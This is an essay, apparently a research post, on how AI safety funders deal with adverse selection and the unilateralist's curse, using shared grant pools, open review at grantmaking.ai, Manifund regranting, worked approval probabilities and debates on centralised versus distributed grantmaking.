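The platform also lets funders give people budgets for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it at least that much, the first $10,000 of the award refills their budget. Someone who can pay within days can support a project before anyone has rejected it. However, the refund depends on later evaluators, so people are encouraged to guess what they will like. Funders may also partly refund grants to projects that narrowly missed an award, or give larger budgets to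 people whose grants evaluators later rate highly.

### Mowshowitz's hopes and worries

Mowshowitz expects people who can sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI to give a lot of new money to philanthropy. He fears that without something like Lightcone Commons, much of it will go to safe, familiar choices or to cautious regranting organisations. He describes such organisations as bureaucratic, worried about "negative selection" (apparently another name for adverse selection) and prone to correlated mistakes. New donors may also fall for predatory applicants, miss small or strange projects, or wait years before giving.

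Mowshowitz counts fear of a bad applicant pool as a problem, alongside the bad applicants themselves. Lightcone Commons lets a wary funder hear the case for a strange project from someone who has studied it. He hopes that mainstream foundations will eventually use the process too, even with their own evaluators and for causes he cares less about.

Mowshowitz's main worry is that people may stop speaking frankly to an evaluator who they know can direct large sums to them. He had not noticed this during his years with SFF, which made him less worried, but he planned to watch for it. He believes funders trust him because he spends his time trying to understand things and share what he learns, and he doesn't want grantmaking to replace that.

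If his worry came true, the pool would protect less well against adverse selection. Evaluators often learn about an applicant's weaknesses in ordinary conversation, and people who hope for a grant, or have friends who do, would have a reason to keep quiet.

The work could also leave evaluators with less time to inform donors outside the platform. Mowshowitz published long public guides to charities in 2024 and 2025. In December 2026, he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had not had time to update the guide, and instead described Lightcone Commons and gave some top choices.

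### Open comments at grantmaking.ai

Donors who join Lightcone Commons must expect to give at least $50,000 in a round, and Habryka first speaks to them about confidentiality. On grantmaking.ai, anyone can read most of each application. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced the site's first round on 29 June. The round offered $1 million, mostly in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with decisions due by 28 July. Applicants could keep some sensitive details private.

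The three reviewers were Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has given more than $1.5 million to charity. The site also set aside $100,000 of the money for the best commenters to give away. That gives people who know something useful about an applicant a reason to post it where other donors can see it.

The site shows more about other funders' grants than about their refusals. Applicants agreed to update their pages if they received money from elsewhere during the round, but the announcement included no similar request for rejections. The form had a space for pasting earlier applications, which could at least show that the applicant had approached another funder. Reviewers could also leave private comments, which donors could ask to see, so a donor who read only the public page might miss the most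 serious doubts.

In a comment on the announcement, Ethan Cole warned that reviewers might be swayed by the first few comments or by well-known names. He suggested collecting their initial views privately and then recording how discussion changed them. Brooks replied that the team had considered preventing reviewers from seeing each other's scores but decided against it for this round.

Hiding the scores could make reviewers' decisions more accurate. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority, a project is equally likely to be good or weak, and each reviewer's own impression is right two times in three. If they judge independently, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the figure drops to 67 per cent. The second reviewer's independence matters most. If only the third defers, and does so only when the first two agree, the figure stays at 74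 per cent because the first two have already settled the vote.

Public review may also change who applies. Suppose 20 good projects and 80 weak ones would otherwise apply. If a quarter of the good applicants stay away because they can get money without exposing their plans to criticism, the share of good projects falls from 20 to about 16 per cent. The same thing happens in Akerlof's used-car market, where owners of good cars keep them. If a quarter of the weak applicants stay away instead, because they fear that readers will find their mistakes, the share rises to 25 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured which group public review deters more.

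Open comments are a poor place for accusations about a person's conduct. In November 2026, Nathan Young asked in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* how Lightcone Commons could avoid repeating the errors of 2022. He wanted AI safety to have a way to report concerns, but didn't know how to keep this from discouraging people. Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would judge disputes on behalf of various groups and events. A funder could then rely on the findings of an investigation instead of a rumour or the absence of complaints on an applicant's public page.

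### Manifund's project pages and AI Safety Impact Markets

Manifund's public pages show how much a project wants and how much it has raised there. Manifund's *lightcone infrastructure* lists $82,005 raised towards a goal of $1 million. That total leaves out money from elsewhere, so a donor who saw only those figures might wrongly conclude that most funders had looked at Lightcone and refused. Lightcone has since launched Lightcone Commons. Regrantors also do not have to read any particular proposal, so a project with no donations may have had no serious readers.

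The comments are more informative than the total because regrantors sometimes use them to explain why they gave or what worried them. People who read a proposal and decide against it have less reason to comment, so a page can show several endorsements without showing that others declined.

AI Safety Impact Markets, the platform Dawn Drescher co-founded, tried to make donors' track records useful to others. Projects described their plans in public, and donors registered their contributions. Donors who supported successful projects early earned higher scores, and their later donations counted for more in the platform's rankings. The scoring rewarded donors for finding good projects that larger funders had missed.

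A high-scoring donor's support is a recommendation, but a lack of support could mean the donor declined the project or never saw it. These rankings can also amplify one person's mistake. If a trusted donor backs a weak project and others follow, the project rises further in the ranking and attracts more donors. A good project could likewise stay low in the ranking and attract few donors if the first few high-scoring donors ignore it.

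### Projects that the whole pool passes over

Shared pools may make adverse selection harder to handle for small funders outside them. An outside funder who hears only that Lightcone Commons did not support a project can't tell whether evaluators declined it or never read it. A project that five evaluators have independently read and declined is almost certainly weak, while one that none of them read is as promising as any new application.

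Some projects go unfunded only because the money runs out. Lightspeed Grants, which also used the S-process, received about 600 requests in its 2023 round. One of the organisers identified $15–20 million of grants that met the bar they had used at SFF and the LTFF, but expected the round to distribute only $5–10 million. At least $5 million of work that this person considered good enough would therefore have gone unfunded. Mowshowitz similarly wanted to give his choices in SFF's 2026 round far more money than the round had available.

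Money may be less scarce for small projects now. Mckiev, who answered applicants' questions about the grantmaking.ai round, thought there was more funding than there were great applicants. If so, when several public and private pools have left a small project unfunded, a lack of money is less likely to be the cause, and the next funder has more reason to ask what the evaluators thought.

Old comments could make it harder for a rejected project to get funded later. Lightcone Commons plans to let evaluators in later rounds see earlier comments if the commenters shared them widely. Applicants can edit their proposals at any time, so a criticism written in August may be about a plan that the applicant has changed by January. Keeping a dated copy of the proposal each evaluator read would let later readers check whether the applicant had fixed the problem.

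Parikh arranged for Lowe Lundin, head of the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, to recommend how the LTFF's money should be spent in the first round, although the LTFF's managers kept the final decision. If an unfunded applicant from that round later applies to his fund, Lundin may already know whether the evaluators disliked the project, ran out of money or never read the application.

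## Weak and harmful projects when any funder can say yes

If a funder pays for a weak project that others had good reason to decline, it loses the money and whatever else that money could have paid for. If the project is harmful, the damage can be many times larger than the grant, and other people bear it. For example, a $10,000 grant for a report that nobody reads wastes $10,000, but the same sum spent on tactless lobbying could make officials less willing to listen to anyone who works on AI safety.

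A small funder should therefore worry more about a project that another funder has declined if declined projects are often dangerous and not just poor value.

### Zhang's rejected applications

The cases in Linch Zhang's 2023 post include both weak and harmful projects. Zhang merged some of them to protect the applicants, so the cases don't show how often each problem came up.

Some applicants made their work sound newer or better than it was. One was the academic whose "new" line of research turned out to be a common one. Another wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a discipline that rarely contributes to it. Zhang found someone in that general field whom colleagues could vouch for. This person said the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the field's usual standards, but did not know the applicant's subfield and could have been wrong. The main risk of funding either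 project was wasting money.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed one application that was full of buzzwords and came with a few endorsements from people in the community. After reading it closely and discussing it, they still could not tell how the work differed from other capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. A safety grant for such work could do harm by speeding up the technology the funder is worried about, though a small grant would probably speed it up very little, given how much AI companies spend on the same thing.

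Other applicants had disappointed the LTFF before. One had received a research grant, produced no results and never explained why. Others had produced results so mediocre that the fund thought its money would do more good elsewhere. Zhang called this perhaps the most common reason on the list. Another funder could discover much of this by asking to see what earlier grants had produced.

The cases most likely to involve harm concerned the applicants themselves. In one, another grantmaker warned Zhang about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. In another, a fellow manager had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang investigated and found enough to refuse. Zhang's examples of grounds for refusal include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, workplace mistreatment and broken contracts. None of these would appear in a proposal, so a second funder who relied on it could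 easily support the person.

These cases are not typical, since most rejections are about cost-effectiveness rather than danger. Zhang also thought it risky to assume that every unfunded project has a hidden flaw, because funders miss many good ones.

Worries about one applicant proved unfounded, and Zhang concluded from this case that too much caution can do more harm than good. A commenter called Elizabeth had feared that readers would assume every LTFF rejection was justified, and welcomed this admission.

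### The unilateralist's curse

Zhang noted that a funder who pays for everything that looks good on its merits will run into the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a situation in which several people all want what is best overall, and each can use their own judgement to take an action that affects everyone. If the action is harmful, the more people who could take it, the more likely one of them will mistake it for a good idea. For instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

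Unlike adverse selection, the unilateralist's curse can arise even when no funder knows more than the others, and the funders need not be optimists. A harmful project gets funded if just one funder overestimates it enough to pay, even if all the others turn it down. The outcome therefore depends on the most favourable opinion, which tends to become more extreme as the number of funders assessing the project grows.

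If each of *N* funders wrongly approves a harmful project with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each funder wrongly approves a harmful project 5 per cent of the time, the project gets money 23 per cent of the time when five funders consider it and 40 per cent when ten do. Having more funders also helps good projects. If each funder approves a good project half the time, at least one of five will back it 97 per cent of the time.

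| Funders who consider the project | Chance a good project gets money | Chance a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% |

Most of the benefit of adding funders comes from the first few. Going from one funder to five raises a good project's chance of being funded by 47 percentage points and a harmful project's by 18. Going from five to ten adds only 3 points for the good project but another 17 for the harmful one.

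In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the chance that a harmful project is approved depends on how harmful it is. Each funder's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single funder approves the project 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four does so about half the time. At two standard deviations below zero, at least one of five approves it only 11 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore worst for projects that are mildly harmful, or whose harm is hard to foresee.

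The chance that a project gets money depends on how many funders assess it. That chance stays at 5 per cent if only one of the ten funders sees the project, or if all ten make exactly the same mistakes. Real funders share some of their errors, so the true figures are probably lower than those in the table.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) tested whether people allow for the unilateralist's curse, in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. AI researchers, doctors, elected policymakers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played economic games. Participants often went ahead when an action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Some held back because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome, but overall people acted too often.

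This fear of blame reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A few funders considering an obviously sensitive project may therefore be fairly careful, but dozens of donors considering a project that looks ordinary are less likely to be.

### What the remedies ask of a grantmaker

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by sharing information, allowing for the curse in their own estimates, or letting the group decide.

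A grantmaker can share information by contacting other funders who may have considered the project and comparing reasons as well as verdicts. This takes time, and the grantmaker may not know who the other funders are. People often still disagree after hearing the same facts. If the project involves dangerous knowledge, describing it to other funders may spread that knowledge.

A grantmaker can allow for the curse without communicating with other funders. It asks what the project would be worth if every other funder that considered it had declined, because its grant determines whether the project goes ahead only in that case. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each funder approves 50 per cent of good projects and 5 per cent of harmful ones. If one funder likes the project, the chance that it is good rises to 91 per cent. But if four others have independently considered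 it and declined, the chance is only 43 per cent. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the funder should then decline the project even though it likes it.

The paper also calculates how much more cautious people should be. In its example, a project's value and each person's error both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, which half of all projects would receive. If two people can act, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1, and any one person would give only about a quarter of projects an estimate that high.

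*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people fall victim to the unilateralist's curse only if they act on their first impression. A rational person who expects everyone else to act on theirs will infer from the others' inaction that they all think the project is a bad idea, and will hold back too. This reasoning is less reliable for grants, because the other funders may never have seen the project. If every funder held back for this reason, their inaction would no longer be evidence against a project, and good projects would go unfunded.

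Letting the group decide means that members follow its decision even when they disagree. They might obey existing laws and conventions, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though not that person's own errors. Bostrom and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1974 agreement among American microbiologists to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

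In the paper's model, a majority vote does almost as well as knowing the project's true value, but it does less well when funders are highly selective. With five funders and the approval rates used here, a majority would approve a harmful project only 0.1 per cent of the time, but a good one only half the time. Requiring two approvals is a better compromise, because it cuts a harmful project's chance of approval from 23 to 2 per cent while cutting a good project's only from 97 to 81 per cent. A small funder could adopt this rule for sensitive projects by looking for one other grantmaker who would also fund them.

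Giving every funder a veto would create the opposite bias. A good project that needed money from all five funders would get it only 3 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse, because one person's mistake again decides the outcome for everyone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also concedes that its principle might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone defying their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in defence of unilateral action. The earlier paper suggests that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged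 independence so strongly that the curse helped to correct the balance. Funders caught in an information cascade could resemble those societies. They already copy one another's refusals too readily, so more conformity would make their decisions worse.

### Seed investors and the worst projects

Austin Chen thought this kind of funding was more like seed investment than like admitting a class at Harvard. A university benefits from high average quality because its students learn from one another and its prestige depends on them. Chen conceded, however, that impact is harder to measure than a start-up's finances and that a record with few bad grants might attract more donors.

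Jeff Kaufman objected that a grant can do harm beyond its cost, and his objection also covered grants to people who might use poor judgement about dangerous information. Chen imagines two sets of 100 projects. The first has one project worth +1,000 and four worth −100 each, and the second has two worth +1,000 each and three worth −1,000 each.

Funding everything would gain 600 in the first set and lose 1,000 in the second, although the second has more very good projects and fewer harmful ones. The second total is lower only because each harmful project does ten times as much damage. If its three harmful projects were worth −100 each, the total would be +1,700. Funding everything is worthwhile only if the harmful projects are no worse than −250 each in the first set, or about −667 each in the second.

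In practice, funders screen projects before paying for them. The next table applies the approval rates of 50 and 5 per cent to both sets and leaves out the cost of the grants.

| How five funders decide | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | +600 | −1,000 |
| Any one funder can approve | +878 | +1,259 |
| Two must approve | +803 | +1,557 |
| A majority must approve | +500 | +997 |

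Letting any funder say yes works best in the first set, but requiring another approval is better in the second. Chen expected real projects to resemble the first set. He also thought the best projects often look unpromising at first, so extra screening would lose some of them. Kaufman gave no figures, and nobody appears to have measured how harmful the worst AI safety projects are.

The results also depend on how well funders recognise harm. If each funder approved 25 per cent of harmful projects instead of 5 per cent, funding any project that one of them approved would lose about 350 in the second set, while requiring two approvals would still gain about 520.

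Chen said he had often heard Kaufman's argument in discussions of impact markets, where early backers can profit if a project later proves valuable. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that these backers gain from good outcomes but aren't penalised for bad ones. Suppose a project has a 30 per cent chance of being worth +1,000 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth −1,000. Its expected value is −400, but a backer rewarded only for good outcomes would value it at +300. A grantmaker faces a milder version of this incentive if donors hear about the successes but not the harm.

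### Evidence since 2025

Manifund has since tried to show that one success can justify the budget of a whole programme. *Regranting in 2026* estimates that the $143,000 Manifund's regrantors gave the research group Timaeus in 2023 has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget for all of Manifund's regranting to date. To calculate this growth, Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million grant to Resolution, the organisation Timaeus merged with. That share is $32 million, or 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023.

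If Timaeus deserves less than about 14 per cent of the credit, its early grant doesn't cover the whole budget. The calculation also measures how much money a group later attracted rather than how much good it did. A harmful project would score zero at worst, and could score highly if other funders liked it. The Timaeus result therefore supports Chen's view that a few grants can have enormous returns, but it doesn't address Kaufman's argument.

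Wasted grants are easier to find than harmful ones. *Review of past grants* examined a $100,000 grant from EA Funds to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. The money may well have been wasted, but there is no sign that the grant did harm or that another funder had declined the project.

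A dispute about harm arose in April 2025, when three employees of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, left to found Mechanize. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that the company's stated goal was the "full automation of all work". Some critics thought its founders were using what they had learned with safety funding to speed up AI. Defenders replied that the founders had long been open about doubting the usual arguments for AI risk, and that they believed faster automation would do a great deal of good. Funders who disagree about the benefits of faster automation would also disagree about whether this outcome was harmful.

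Either way, Epoch was not a case of adverse selection, because the largest AI safety funder supported it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, and another $22.7 million in October 2026. Even a well-informed funder can't reliably predict what a grantee's staff will do next. Zhang used to check projects less for harm if Open Philanthropy had funded them, which would have given little protection here.

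There appears to be no public case in which a small AI safety funder paid for a project that a larger one had declined as dangerous and serious harm followed. This is only weak reassurance, because funders rarely publish their reasons for declining, and damage such as an official's lost trust is hard to trace to a particular grant.

### One funder or many

Before the FTX collapse, effective altruists debated whether a few large funders were safer than many small ones. In *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, MathiasKB (2022) worried that about a dozen people were giving away hundreds of millions of dollars. They had similar backgrounds and networks, so they were likely to overlook the same talented applicants. MathiasKB compared them to antivirus programs that each detect 90 per cent of viruses. Using two of them raises the detection rate to 99 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but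 adds nothing if both miss the same viruses.

Stefan Schubert replied that more independent funders could also mean more money for harmful projects. The antivirus comparison leaves out false alarms. If each program wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe files, two unrelated programs would together wrongly flag almost 10 per cent. Schubert did not claim that centralised funding was best, but thought people were too quick to dismiss it. He added that centralisation depends on how much grantmakers talk to one another as well as how many there are.

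Michael Plant answered that the curse was only one consideration. Many separate funders will approve some projects they shouldn't, but a central funder will miss some it should support, and it isn't obvious which mistake is worse. MathiasKB agreed with Schubert that the curse was a good argument for keeping funding centralized in many areas, and suggested trying other kinds of grantmaking outside hazardous fields.

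Ivy Mazzola doubted that centralisation prevented much harm, because people with a risky idea could often find money elsewhere, especially in a fashionable field such as AI. Mazzola wanted funders to tell these applicants that their project seemed dangerous and offer them a call with a specialist. This could persuade applicants to drop a harmful project, whereas those refused without explanation can take the same plan to the next funder.

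Another commenter, evelynciara, suggested that a central team could remove clearly bad projects and let many funders choose among the rest. Suppose the team caught nine in ten harmful projects and wrongly removed one in ten good ones. Five independent funders would then support 2 per cent of harmful projects and 87 per cent of good ones. Requiring two funders to approve each project would also let through 2 per cent of harmful projects, but 81 per cent of good ones. However, the team would have to be very good at spotting harm, and no funder could support a good project that the team had removed by mistake.

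The number of people who can say yes has grown since that debate. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders in mid-2026, though some give money through others and several would never consider a small project. If Manifund raises $5 million, it wants to give 15 proven regrantors initial budgets of $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of opportunities the professional would miss.

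If all 35 regrantors independently considered a harmful project, and each had a 5 per cent chance of approving it, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one approved it. But far fewer are likely to read any one proposal, and Manifund's public comments allow one regrantor to warn the others. Comments can also spread enthusiasm. Manifund thinks early public comments by two of its regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

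The LTFF's successor plans to be fast and "tolerant of failure", according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. This is reasonable for projects whose worst outcome is achieving nothing, since the fund can lose only the grant. The fund could require a second approval for the few applications that involve dangerous information or sensitive dealings with officials and still keep most of its speed.
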